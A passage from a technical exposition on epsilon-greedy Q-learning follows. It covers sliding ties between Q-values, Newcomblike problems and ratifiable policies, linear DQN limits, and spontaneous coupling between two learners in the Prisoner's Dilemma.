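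When a season ends, the Q-value of the previously best price falls from 3 towards 1. After about 42 rounds it drops below the Q-value of the other price, which has risen only from 1.09 to 1.28, and the algorithm switches to that other price. On the fluid path this repeats every season. Each price is greedy half of the time over the year, so the agent learns neither, although it plays the better price in seven rounds out of eight.

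In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ranking of actions can also keep changing. When Banchio and Mantegazza let Alice and Bob start with different Q-values, the fluid path became chaotic. It spent most of its time close to a tie between cooperation and defection without settling there, and each player's ranking kept reversing.

### How often the agent plays a learned action

An agent can learn an action without playing it in every round, but if ε is small, it plays the action more than occasionally unless there is a tie.

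If an action has the strictly highest Q-value from some round on, an epsilon-greedy agent with n actions plays it with probability 1 − ε + ε/n in each later round. By the law of large numbers, the action's play frequency converges to this probability. Conjeaud obtains the equivalent expression 1 − ε(n − 1)/n for an exploring learner that has settled on defection. The agent plays the action less than half of the time when ε exceeds n/(2(n − 1)), which is given in the last column of the table.

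| Number of actions | Play frequency at ε = 0.1 | Play frequency at ε = 0.5 | Below one half if ε exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 95% | 75% | never |
| 3 | 93% | 67% | 0.75 |
| 15 | 91% | 53% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 90% | 51% | 0.51 |

So with two actions, the agent plays the one with the strictly higher value at least half of the time, whatever ε is. With 100 actions and ε = 0.99, it plays the highest-valued action in about 2 per cent of rounds, though still more often than any other.

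As ε rises, the frequency of a joint outcome falls faster than the frequency of either agent's preferred action. If Alice and Bob both permanently rank D first, they defect together with probability (1 − ε/2)², which is about 90 per cent at ε = 0.1 but less than half once ε exceeds about 0.59. Above that level, two agents who had learned defection by the formal definition would fail the more-than-half test that Banchio and Mantegazza apply to their simulations.

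At a tie, the play frequency also depends on the greedy share τ. It equals ε/n + τ(1 − ε), because the agent plays the action with probability 1 − ε + ε/n when the action is greedy and ε/n when it is not. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an action with a greedy share of one tenth has a play frequency of 14 per cent. The agent has still learned this action if its Q-value stays exactly tied for highest.

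## A single learner whose own policy changes its payoffs

Two Q-values can stay tied forever even when only one agent is learning. This can happen if the agent's payoffs depend on its own policy, for instance because someone predicts what it will do. With one learner and two actions, there are only two Q-values to follow, so this is the simplest setting in which to see what happens at a switching surface.

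### A predictor that knows the odds

In each round, a learner chooses between actions a and b while a predictor guesses its choice. The predictor knows the learner's current probabilities and draws its guess from them, independently of the learner's draw. Action a pays A if the predictor guessed b, and action b pays B if the predictor guessed a. If the guess is right, the learner gets nothing. There is no future term (γ = 0). This example was constructed as an illustration and is not a published result, although *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which A and B are equal.

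Let p = 1 − ε/2 be the probability of the greedy action and e = ε/2 that of the other. While a is greedy, a pays Ae on average and b pays Bp. While b is greedy, a pays Ap and b pays Be. With A = 1, B = 9 and ε = 0.1, the averages are:

| | Average payoff of a | Average payoff of b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While a is greedy | 0.05 | 8.55 |
| While b is greedy | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Neither action can stay greedy permanently, because the action that is not greedy always has the higher payoff. If a stayed greedy, Q(a) would approach 0.05 and Q(b) would approach 8.55, so b would overtake a. If b stayed greedy, Q(a) would approach 0.95 and Q(b) would approach 0.45, so a would overtake b.

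On the fluid path, the switching surface is the line where Q(a) = Q(b). Let q be the common value at some point on it. The fluid equation gives two different velocities there, depending on which action is greedy. Without the common factor α, they are:

| | Velocity of Q(a) | Velocity of Q(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While a is greedy | peA − pq | peB − eq |
| While b is greedy | peA − eq | peB − pq |

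The rate of change of Q(a) − Q(b) is the first column minus the second. In the example, it is −0.38 − 0.9q while a is greedy and −0.38 + 0.9q while b is greedy. The first rate is negative for any q above zero, so a's lead always shrinks near the line. The second is positive only if q is above about 0.42. If q is below that value, a path coming from a's side crosses the line and b becomes the greedy action. If q is above it, the velocities on both sides point towards the line, so the path cannot leave it.

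On this part of the line the path follows a Filippov solution, which moves at a weighted average of the two velocities. Exactly one such average keeps the two Q-values equal, and the path slides along the line at that velocity. The weight on the velocity for greedy a is a's greedy share τ, so a's play frequency is x = e + τ(p − e). The averaged velocities are

peA − xq for Q(a), and peB − (1 − x)q for Q(b).

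They have to be equal for the tie to hold, and they add up to pe(A + B) − q. Each is therefore half of that sum, and q approaches

q = pe(A + B)

exponentially at rate α/2. At this pseudo-steady state both velocities are zero, which requires xq = peA and (1 − x)q = peB. The play frequencies of a and b are therefore in the ratio A to B.

The ratio follows from what each action earns per round. Whichever action is greedy, the learner plays a while the predictor guesses b with probability pe, and plays b while the predictor guesses a with the same probability. Action a therefore earns peA per round on average, and action b earns peB. Since B is nine times A, the two actions earn the same amount per play only if the learner plays b nine times as often as a.

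In the example, q is 0.0475 × 10 = 0.475. The learner plays a in 10 per cent of rounds, and a is greedy for (0.1 − 0.05)/0.9, or 5.6 per cent, of the time. At the tie, Q(a) − Q(b) falls at 0.8075 while a is greedy and rises at 0.0475 while b is greedy. For these movements to cancel, b must be greedy 17 times as long as a, which again makes a greedy 5.6 per cent of the time.

Every starting point leads to this tie. Neither action can keep its lead, so the path always reaches the line. It may cross once from a's side to b's, but it can return to the line from b's side only above 0.42, where it starts to slide along the line. From then on q moves steadily towards 0.475 and never drops back into the crossing zone. Both actions stay tied for highest, so the learner has learned a, although it plays a in only one round out of ten.

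At the tie, the learner earns only 0.475 per round, whereas picking each action with probability one half would earn 2.5. Even a fixed policy of playing a with probability 0.1, which has the same long-run play frequencies as the learner, would earn 0.9. The learner earns about half of that because it is much more predictable in each round than its long-run frequencies suggest. One action always has probability 0.95, and the predictor guesses right in 90.5 per cent of rounds.

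More exploration can break the tie. The learner can slide to this rest point only if a's play frequency there, 0.1, lies between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2, which requires ε to be below 0.2. At ε = 0.3, b permanently has the higher Q-value, 1.35 against 0.85 for a. The learner then learns only b and plays it 85 per cent of the time.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call problems of this kind Newcomblike decision processes. These are like Markov decision processes, except that payoffs and state changes may depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. In their example, if a self-driving car chose each day at random between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers would treat it the same either way, and careful driving would probably have the higher payoff. But if such cars always drive carefully and people know it, some drivers will cut them off, which makes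 journeys longer and removes part of the safety benefit.

Bell and colleagues borrow a concept from decision theory to describe where a learner can end up in such a problem. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it plays with positive probability has the highest value when the agent follows that policy. In the predictor example, always playing a is not ratifiable, because b would then pay 9 and a would pay nothing. Always playing b fails for the same reason. The only strongly ratifiable policy plays a with probability 0.1, where both actions pay 0.9. Over time, the sliding learner plays the two actions in these proportions, but it does not follow this policy in any single round.

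The central theorem applies to agents that, in the limit, choose only actions with the highest Q-values, and whose Q-values converge to the true values under their policy if that policy converges. Such an agent can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. If it kept playing an action that was worse under the limit policy, that action's Q-value would eventually fall below that of a better action, and the agent would stop playing it. If an action it had abandoned were better, the agent would eventually learn this through exploration.

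The theorem covers Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA when payoffs and state changes vary continuously with the policy, if the agent explores infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. Under the same continuity condition, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo and waits in the predicted city. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise, as in the predictor example with A = B = 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An epsilon-greedy agent always favours one city, so it cannot converge to any policy.

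A ratifiable policy can also be bad. In Newcomb's problem, from which these processes take their name, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds a modest sum. A predictor has put a larger sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent that always takes one box earns 10 and an agent that always takes both earns 5. But under any given policy, taking both pays 5 more than taking one. Always taking both is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it earns half as much as the best policy.

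The loss can be much larger. Bell and colleagues also describe a problem in which both actions carry a penalty of 100(x − ½)², where x is the probability of the first action, and the first action's reward is 1 higher than the second's. The best policy has x = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.50. Since the first action is better under every policy, the only strongly ratifiable policy always plays it, for a reward of −24.

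If the agent doesn't explore every action infinitely often, all actions that the limit policy plays must still have equal values, but the actions it doesn't play could be better. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, so an agent that stops exploring can keep taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. It does so only because it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

Boltzmann exploration lets an agent hold a mixed policy, which removes one obstacle to convergence. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus in which a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The only ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, is also the best policy. Agents converged to it reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem in which agents using Boltzmann exploration almost surely fail to converge.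 Equal mixing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and an agent close to it tends to move further away as it learns.

### When frequencies settle and policies do not

An agent whose policy never converges may still play each action with a stable long-run frequency. Bell and colleagues proved several conditions on these frequencies for problems with a single state, no future term (γ = 0), and exploration that decays to zero.

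If several actions have positive limit frequencies, each must give the same payoff when the agent always plays it. Each must also be unstable, meaning that when the agent mostly plays it, some other action does at least as well. Otherwise the agent could keep playing that action forever. The predictor example meets both conditions, since always playing a or always playing b gives a payoff of zero and makes the other action attractive. The conditions therefore allow a mixture but don't determine its proportions, which here come from calculating the sliding velocities.

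Suppose the agent keeps trying an action but plays it with a limit frequency of zero. Let U be the payoff that each frequently played action earns when the agent always plays it. If exploration isn't concentrated on unusual moments, then either the rare action earns no more than U while the agent is mostly playing one of the frequent actions, or it earns less than U when the agent always plays it.

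The second possibility matters in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes yields 15 while the predictor expects the agent to take one, but only 5 once the agent always takes both. So this result does not rule out an agent that takes one box in almost every round, even though its policy cannot converge to taking one box.

With a fixed ε, the fluid path can stay close to this outcome. At ε = 0.1, Newcomb's problem has a steady state in which taking both boxes has the higher Q-value, and a stable tie in which both Q-values are about 9.47. This calculation is not in the paper. A path that starts close enough to the tie converges to it. Taking one box is then the greedy action 94 per cent of the time, and the learner does it in 89 per cent of rounds. Whenever taking both becomes greedy, the predictor mostly leaves the opaque box empty. The Q-value for taking both then falls quickly because the learner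 updates it often, while the Q-value for taking one box hardly changes and is soon the higher of the two again.

The learner earns an average of 9.47 per round at this tie, against 5.25 at the steady state. The theorem about ratifiable policies does not exclude the tie, because the learner's policy keeps switching and never converges. Two identical learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma face the same kind of problem if their Q-values start equal and follow the fluid path, since each learner's opponent then always has the same action probabilities as the learner itself.

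Action frequencies may not converge either. Bell and colleagues consider rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each action with the same probability as the agent, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They ran five epsilon-greedy agents whose Q-values were each action's average payoff over all past plays. Each agent moved from one favoured action to another, staying with each for longer as time went on. This is to be expected, because new payoffs change an average more slowly as the history grows. They believe the frequencies never converge in this game, but they have no proof.

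These failures come from attaching values to single actions. Bell and colleagues note that agents which attach values to whole policies usually converge to the best policy among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent compares 10 for taking one box with 5 for taking both, and takes one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that evaluates its options by their worst-case expected payoff over a set of hypotheses. This agent found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. It is a proof of concept that handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, so it cannot yet replace Q-learning.

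### Approximate values in a fixed environment

An agent's policy can also change what it learns in an environment that does not react to the policy. This happens when there are too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent computes them from a smaller set of parameters. Updating the estimate for one state-action pair then changes the estimates for others. The parameters tend towards a compromise that best fits the pairs the agent visits often, and its policy determines which pairs those are.

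The best-known method of this kind is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which computes Q-values with a neural network, reuses stored experiences, and takes its targets from a separate copy of the network. Gopalan and Thoppe analysed a simpler form of DQN in *Does DQN Learn?* (2024), a later version of their paper on epsilon-greedy exploration. They kept the stored experiences and the separate copy, but replaced the network with a linear function, which computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the parameters.

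They divide the space of parameters into greedy regions, within which the greedy action in every state stays the same. Inside a region the policy is constant, and the expected motion of the parameters θ follows a linear equation,

dθ/dt = b − Mθ,

where the vector b and the matrix M depend on how often the current policy visits each state and action. Each region has its own equation and usually its own target point, which may lie outside the region. The predictor example has the same structure, since each action's lead pulls the Q-values towards a point where the other action leads.

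Filippov's weighted averages at the boundaries turn these equations into a differential inclusion, which assigns each point a set of permitted velocities instead of a single one. Solutions always exist, but several may start from the same point. For example, if the velocities on both sides of a boundary point away from it, a path that starts on the boundary can leave in either direction.

The main theorem of Gopalan and Thoppe connects the random learner to this inclusion. It assumes learning rates that decline as the classical theorems require, and some technical conditions on the environment and the parameters. In every run where the parameters stay bounded, they then converge to a set with two properties. Each point of the set lies on a solution of the inclusion that stays in the set for all past and future time. It is also possible to get from any point of the set to any other by following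 solutions for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps between them. A stable sliding point is such a set by itself.

These possible limits don't depend on how many experiences the learner stores, how often it refreshes the separate copy or exactly how its learning rates decline. Changing these settings may affect which limit a run reaches, but any bad limit remains possible.

The theorem explains why the three earlier runs, on an example with two states and two actions, ended differently. The differential inclusion has four rest points. Two lie inside greedy regions, one with the best policy and one with a worse policy. The third, where the alternating run ended, lies on a boundary, and paths slide towards it from both sides. The fourth also lies on a boundary but is unstable. The three runs match the three stable points, though Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that these four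 points are the only possible limits. The linear function could represent the optimal Q-values exactly, so the failures do not come from a lack of suitable parameters.

In another two-state example, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the learner converges with probability 1 to the worst of the four deterministic policies. Exploring for longer would not help, because the rest point already reflects the effect of exploration.

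None of this can happen when the learner has a full table of Q-values and a fixed environment. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the largest error in the table then shrinks along every solution, including sliding ones, until all the Q-values are optimal. With a predictor, the environment is no longer fixed, and approximation replaces the full table. Either change alone is enough to let a single learner rest at a tie between two actions whose ranking keeps reversing.

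Borkar's convergence theorem, on which they build, also applies to the predictor example, because it allows jumps in the update and doesn't require a fixed environment. If the learning rate falls as 1/t while ε stays at 0.1, the random learner's Q-values converge with probability 1 to the tie at 0.475. Its greedy action still keeps changing forever, since neither action can permanently have the higher Q-value. With a constant α of 0.05, the fluid path would be a poor approximation, because one success with b raises Q(b) by about 0.43, almost doubling it.

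For linear Q-learning, requiring the parameters to stay bounded is a real restriction. Later work has removed it for a smoother rule that combines Boltzmann choice with additional exploration. According to *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026), the parameters stay bounded under that rule and the rest-point equation has at least one solution. These results left open whether the solution is unique and, outside some special cases, when the learner converges to it.

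## Two epsilon-greedy learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A second learner can replace the predictor. If Alice and Bob use the same algorithm and start with the same Q-values, their Q-values stay equal on the fluid path, so two numbers, Q(C) and Q(D), describe both players.

Banchio and Mantegazza solved this symmetric case completely. Random learners do not stay equal, because they explore at different moments. Unequal starting values make even the fluid path chaotic. But the symmetric case is simple enough to show how two learners can keep cooperating in a game where defection always gives a higher payoff.

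### The flow on each side of the tie

Let p = 1 − ε/2 again be the probability of the greedy action and e = ε/2 that of the other. While C is greedy for both players, Bob cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then pays Alice g(1 + p) on average and defecting pays her 2 + gp, so

dQ(C)/dt = αp [ g(1 + p) − (1 − γ)Q(C) ]

dQ(D)/dt = αe [ 2 + gp + γQ(C) − Q(D) ].

While D is greedy, Bob cooperates with probability e, and

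dQ(C)/dt = αe [ g(1 + e) + γQ(D) − Q(C) ]

dQ(D)/dt = αp [ 2 + ge − (1 − γ)Q(D) ].

Each pair of equations is linear, and the path switches from one pair to the other when the Q-values cross. If it never switched, the Q-values would converge to a fixed point under either pair. In both cases, Q(D) would be higher than Q(C) by 2 − g at that point, because defection gives that much more reward than cooperation whatever Bob does.

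For the second pair, that ranking agrees with the assumption that D is the greedy action, so the fixed point is a true steady state, with Q(D) = (2 + ge)/(1 − γ). With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 20.9 for D and 20.7 for C, and both learners defect in 95 per cent of rounds.

Banchio and Mantegazza's printed formula for Q(C) at this state appears to contain a slip, because it gives 20.62 while their own equations give 20.70. The ranking is the same with either value.

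For the first pair, the Q-values move towards 35.1 for C and 35.3 for D while C is greedy, so D overtakes C before they reach those values. Mutual cooperation therefore has no ordinary steady state, however large g is. Any lasting cooperation must arise on the line where Q(C) = Q(D).

### Three parts of the switching line

Let q be the common value at a point on this line. Without the factor α, and with the same numbers as before, Q(C) − Q(D) changes at a rate of 3.149 − 0.09q while C is greedy and −1.891 + 0.09q while D is greedy. The first rate becomes negative above q = 34.99, and the second becomes positive above q = 21.01. This divides the line into three parts:

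| Common value q | While C is greedy | While D is greedy | What the path does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 21.01 | C's lead grows | D's lead grows | Moves away from the line on either side |
| 21.01 to 34.99 | C's lead grows | D's lead shrinks | Crosses from D's side to C's side |
| Above 34.99 | C's lead shrinks | D's lead shrinks | Slides along the line |

On the top part, the path slides at a weighted average of the two velocities, as it did with the predictor.

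### Where the sliding stops

Banchio and Mantegazza find the rest point by setting the averaged velocity to zero. A different calculation gives the same answer and makes the reason clearer. At a rest point, each Q-value must equal the average target from the rounds in which Alice plays that action. Since the two Q-values are equal and share a future term, cooperating and defecting must earn the same average payoff per play.

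In each round, Alice receives 2, plus g if Bob cooperates, minus (2 − g) if she cooperates. For her two actions to earn the same on average, Bob's cooperation rate must be exactly (2 − g)/g higher in rounds where she cooperates than in rounds where she defects. At g = 1.8, this difference is 11.1 percentage points.

Bob doesn't observe Alice's choice, and their random draws in each round are independent. But their greedy actions change together, so over many rounds their actions are correlated. Let x be the play frequency of cooperation. At every moment, the probability that Alice defects while Bob cooperates is pe, whichever action is greedy, and so is the probability of the reverse. Bob therefore cooperates in a fraction 1 − pe/x of the rounds in which Alice cooperates, and in a fraction pe/(1 − x) of those in which she defects. The condition for the tie becomes

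1 − pe / [ x(1 − x) ] = (2 − g)/g.

This equation has two solutions. The smaller one corresponds to a point on the bottom part of the line, which paths leave. The larger one is

x = ½ + ½ √[ 1 − 2peg/(g − 1) ],

and it gives the pseudo-steady state in which the sliding ends. Each player's average payoff there is 2 + 2(g − 1)x per round, so the common Q-value is

q = [ 2 + 2(g − 1)x ] / (1 − γ).

In the example, x is 0.943 and q is 35.09. Without exploration, constant mutual cooperation would give a Q-value of 36 and constant mutual defection 20. Cooperation's greedy share is (x − e)/(p − e), or 99.3 per cent. These values agree with the formulas for the location of the tie and the greedy share in Proposition 1 and Corollary 1 of Banchio and Mantegazza.

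Defection is the greedy action the remaining 0.7 per cent of the time. Including exploration, each player defects in 5.7 per cent of rounds. Bob cooperates in 95.0 per cent of rounds when Alice cooperates and in 83.9 per cent when she defects. This difference of 11.1 points, multiplied by 1.8, is worth 0.2 to Alice, which exactly cancels the 0.2 she gains by defecting.

Neither α nor γ affects x, because the discount factor γ only rescales the Q-values and the learning rate α only changes how quickly they converge. Near the tie, the remaining distance shrinks at rate α(1 − γ), so at α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9 it falls to 37 per cent of its starting size in about 200 rounds.

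### The exploration threshold

The tie needs a correlation of (2 − g)/g between the players' actions, and exploration limits how strong the correlation can be. It is zero if one action is always greedy, because then the players' independent random draws cause all the variation in their play. It is strongest when each action is greedy half of the time. In that case x is one half, and the left-hand side of the condition equals 1 − 4pe, which is (1 − ε)². A tie in which the learners can rest therefore exists only if (1 − ε)² is greater than (2 − g)/g, or

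ε < 1 − √[ (2 − g)/g ].

Banchio and Mantegazza write this threshold as ε(g). Above it, every path from equal starting values leads to the steady state at defection. Below it, the tie also exists, and the starting values determine which of the two the learners reach. Banchio and Mantegazza give the correct direction in Proposition 1 but reverse it in the discussion that follows in the 2023 text, where they write that the cooperative state requires a large enough exploration rate.

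*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* independently derives the same threshold for the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. The threshold is one minus the square root of the cost-to-benefit ratio. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is a donation game with a cost of 2 − g and a benefit of g, plus a constant payment of 2 per round, so the two formulas agree.

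The table shows how the threshold rises with g, and what the tie looks like at ε = 0.1:

| g | Threshold for ε | Time C is greedy at ε = 0.1 | Play frequency of D at ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 86% | 17% |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 95% | 9.1% |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 98% | 6.8% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 99.3% | 5.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.77 | 99.7% | 5.3% |

As g rises, Alice gains less by defecting and more from Bob's cooperation, so a weaker correlation is enough to hide the advantage of defection. At ε = 0.1, the tie exists for any g above about 1.105.

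As exploration increases, the tie weakens gradually and then disappears abruptly. At g = 1.8, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the play frequency of defection from 5.7 to 30 per cent. As ε approaches the threshold of 0.667, cooperation's greedy share and play frequency both fall to one half. Just above the threshold, defection is always the greedy action, and the players cooperate only when exploring, in a third of rounds.

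### The cycle behind the tie

On the fluid path the learners rest at a point. Learners with ordinary step sizes cycle around this point, and the cycles shrink to it as the steps become smaller. The mechanism is easiest to follow round by round with α = 0.05, starting when all the Q-values are near 35.1 and both players rank C slightly higher than D.

Alice tries D about once in 20 rounds. Bob is usually cooperating when she does, so she receives 3.8, and Q(D) rises by about 0.015. After enough tries, Q(D) overtakes Q(C), and she defects in 19 rounds out of 20. Bob now receives only 1.8 when he cooperates, and each such round lowers his Q(C) by about 0.085, so he soon ranks D first as well.

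Once both players defect, each receives 2, and every round of mutual defection lowers Q(D) by about 0.075, which undoes about five successful tries. Q(C) hardly changes, because the players now cooperate only when they explore, and its value still comes mostly from rounds in which both cooperated. Within a few rounds Q(D) falls below Q(C) again, both players return to cooperation, and the slow rise of Q(D) starts over.

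In the fluid equations, when Q(C) and Q(D) are tied, Q(D) gains on Q(C) by about 0.0005 per unit of time while C is the greedy action and loses 0.063 while D is. For these movements to cancel, cooperation has to be the greedy action about 134 times as long as defection.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between independent learners' estimates "spontaneous coupling". Alice would learn that cooperating is the worse choice if she often cooperated while Bob defected, or defected while he cooperated. But the coupled learners mostly change their greedy actions at nearly the same time, so these mismatched rounds come almost entirely from exploration. Alice therefore mostly experiences mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and her payoff is 1.6 higher when both cooperate.

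Alice's estimates are accurate averages of the payoffs she received. They are misleading only as predictions of what would happen if she changed her action and Bob did not. At a randomly chosen moment, defecting for one round and then returning to the action with the highest estimate is worth 35.28 on average, and cooperating for one round is worth 35.08. Alice estimates both at 35.09 because a disproportionate share of her defections happen when Bob is defecting too.

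### Has either learner converged to defection?

"Converges to defection" can be read in different ways that agree at an ordinary steady state but disagree at the tied state. The table compares the two states at g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1.

| Reading | Tied state | Steady state at defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q(D) equals the average value of defecting | No, it is 0.19 too low | Yes |
| The Q-values settle at a point where D is highest or tied | Yes | Yes |
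| D is highest or tied at all late times | Yes | Yes |
| D is strictly highest at all late times | No | Yes |
| D is greedy most of the time | No, 0.7% of the time | Yes, always |
| Each player defects in most rounds | No, 5.7% of rounds | Yes, 95% of rounds |
| Both defect together in most rounds | No, 0.9% of rounds | Yes, 90% of rounds |

The second and third rows correspond to the formal definitions of converging on an action and learning it. By these definitions, each player converges on and learns both defection and cooperation at the tie.

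Saying that an agent "learned to defect" at the tie is therefore formally correct, but it leaves out almost everything about the agent's behaviour. The play frequencies describe that behaviour better. The players cooperate together in about 90 per cent of rounds and earn an average of 3.51 each, compared with 2.08 at the defection state.

Playing the dominant strategy would not help Alice if Bob kept learning. If a program that defects in every round replaced her, Bob's Q-value for D would end up permanently higher than his Q-value for C, and the program would earn only 2.09 per round, from his exploratory cooperation. At the tie, Alice would gain 0.2 in any single round by defecting, but both players earn more because they fail to learn this.

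Banchio and Mantegazza regard spontaneous coupling as a form of collusion. They argue that its outcomes look just like those of a market in which firms cannot observe each other perfectly and keep prices high by punishing suspected undercutting. The phases of mutual defection look like price wars, but they happen because a few successful tries made defection look better, not because these memoryless learners punish each other.

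By contrast, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* attributes the tie to "insufficient exploration and biased value estimates", and sets it aside to look for conditions where cooperation is really the better choice. Both descriptions fit the equations. But at g = 1.8, any exploration rate below two thirds is insufficient in this sense, and Banchio and Mantegazza note that studies of Q-learning in games usually use 0.1 or less. Whether the sellers' estimates are biased also makes little difference to a customer paying the high price.

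### Which state the learners reach

Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting values. If both learners start with C ahead, however slightly, the symmetric path leads to the tie. D can catch up only on the sliding part of the line, because that is the only part where C's lead shrinks.

If D starts ahead, either outcome is possible. With the numbers of the example, if Q(D) starts below 20.9 and Q(C) starts below Q(D), D stays ahead and the path ends at the defection state. But if Q(D) starts high, mutual defection lowers it, and it may fall below Q(C). For example, with starting values of 30 for D and 20 for C, both players begin by defecting. After about 370 rounds the two Q-values meet at 22.5, and C moves ahead. Both values then rise towards 35.

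If Q(D) starts at 30, Q(C) only needs to start above about 15.9 for the learners to end at the tie. This is partly because a high Q(D) also raises the target for Q(C) through the future term, so occasional cooperation pushes Q(C) up even though Bob is mostly defecting. Optimistic starting values, which programmers often choose to make an agent try every action, therefore favour cooperation here.

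### Simulated learners

Banchio and Mantegazza simulated the learners with the example's settings (α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9) for 100,000 rounds at various values of g. Every Q-value started above 2g/(1 − γ), the value of permanent mutual cooperation. By their more-than-half test, the learners settled on mutual defection only at low values of g, and they mostly cooperated at high values.

The cooperation was imperfect and came in irregular cycles. In a sample run at g = 1.8, Q(C) was usually the higher value in the last 500 rounds. From time to time Q(C) dropped below Q(D), both players switched to defection, Q(D) fell almost at once, and they switched back. This is the same cycle described above, but here the two learners' Q-values were free to differ. The share of time in which the simulated learners ranked cooperation first came close to the greedy share that Corollary 1 predicts.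 Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the remaining gap to the differences that always develop between two random learners.

Conjeaud simulated the same game with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. After 100,000 rounds at g = 1.7 and ε = 0.1, the Q-values from 1,000 runs formed two separate clusters, one with high values for both actions and one with low values, as expected with two attracting states. For his settings, the fluid equations give about 66 for the tie and about 42 for Q(D) at the defection state. He also found that raising either learner's exploration rate shortened the phases of mutual cooperation, because that learner then updates Q(D) more often and Q(D) catches up with Q(C) sooner.

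However, Conjeaud detected no coupling for g below 1.4, even though the fluid equations allow it at g = 1.3 for any ε up to 0.27. He suggests that his detection method may be responsible, but concludes that learners reach the coupled state with negligible probability when g is that low. Another possible cause is that random learners go through phases in which only one of them defects, and the symmetric path leaves these out.

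The threshold is therefore better read as the value of ε above which the symmetric fluid path cannot rest at a tie than as a prediction that random learners will cooperate at any lower ε. The simulations also cover only a finite time, and discrete-time analyses such as Xu and Zhao's raise doubts about whether the coupling lasts in the long run.

### The same flow as Newcomb's problem

The symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma has the same fluid equations as a single learner in Newcomb's problem, apart from a constant payment. This equivalence is an original calculation, not a result from the papers discussed here.

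Let g be the prize in the opaque box and 2 − g the amount in the transparent one. As before, the predictor draws its guess from the learner's current action probabilities. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability y, then on average taking only that box pays gy and taking both pays gy + 2 − g.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players currently cooperate with probability y, cooperating pays g + gy and defecting pays 2 + gy. Both payoffs are exactly g higher than in Newcomb's problem:

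| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box / cooperate | gy | gy + g |
| Take both boxes / defect | gy + 2 − g | gy + 2 |

Adding g to every payoff raises every Q-value by g/(1 − γ). If the starting Q-values are raised by the same amount, the switches, the greedy share and the threshold for ε stay the same. Multiplying all the payoffs and Q-values by a constant also leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so only the ratio of the two prizes matters for these results, not their sizes.

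Bell and colleagues' version, with prizes of 10 and 5, therefore corresponds to g = 4/3. At ε = 0.1, the tie condition gives x = 0.894, which is the 89 per cent one-boxing rate found earlier. The tie disappears when ε exceeds 0.29.

In Newcomb's problem, taking one box brings a high reward because the predictor knows the learner's probabilities. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no predictor, and Bob's greedy action is informative about Alice's only because the two learners have had similar experiences.

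The equivalence does not extend to random learners. The predictor's guesses always follow the learner's probabilities, even after an unusual run of payoffs, whereas Bob's probabilities match Alice's only while both rank their actions in the same order. When one learner's ranking changes first, their probabilities differ until the payoffs change the other's ranking in the same way.

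## How unequal update rates distort comparisons, and what counterfactual payoffs change

Alice and Bob can keep cooperating even though they never stop exploring and so have data on both actions. But each player's data on the two actions come from different periods of the other's behaviour.

A Q-value is a weighted average of past targets, and the weight on old targets shrinks only when the agent tries that action again. Suppose Alice and Bob both switch from cooperation to defection and, except when exploring, defect for 50 rounds. At α = 0.05, rounds since the switch then make up about 91 per cent of the weight in Alice's Q(D) but only 12 per cent in her Q(C). She is therefore comparing defection against a defecting Bob with cooperation against a Bob who mostly cooperates.

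Banchio and Mantegazza measure this imbalance by the relative learning rate of an action, which is its own update speed as a share of the total:

RLR(a) = α_a / Σ_b α_b.

For an epsilon-greedy Q-learner, α_a is α times the probability of playing a. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the greedy action has a relative learning rate of 0.95 and the other action has 0.05. An agent's own exploration affects its fluid equations only through these rates.

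### How the advantage of defection gets lost

Let Δ be Q(D) − Q(C). When the two Q-values are tied at q, the fluid equations of the Prisoner's Dilemma give

dΔ/dt = α { p(D)(2 − g) + [p(D) − p(C)] · [r̄(C) − (1 − γ)q] }.

This way of splitting the equation follows from Banchio and Mantegazza's model but does not appear in their paper. The term p(D)(2 − g) is the true advantage of defecting, scaled by how often Alice defects, and it is always positive. The rest is a distortion that depends on whether cooperating currently yields more or less than (1 − γ)q, the payoff per round that the tied estimates imply.

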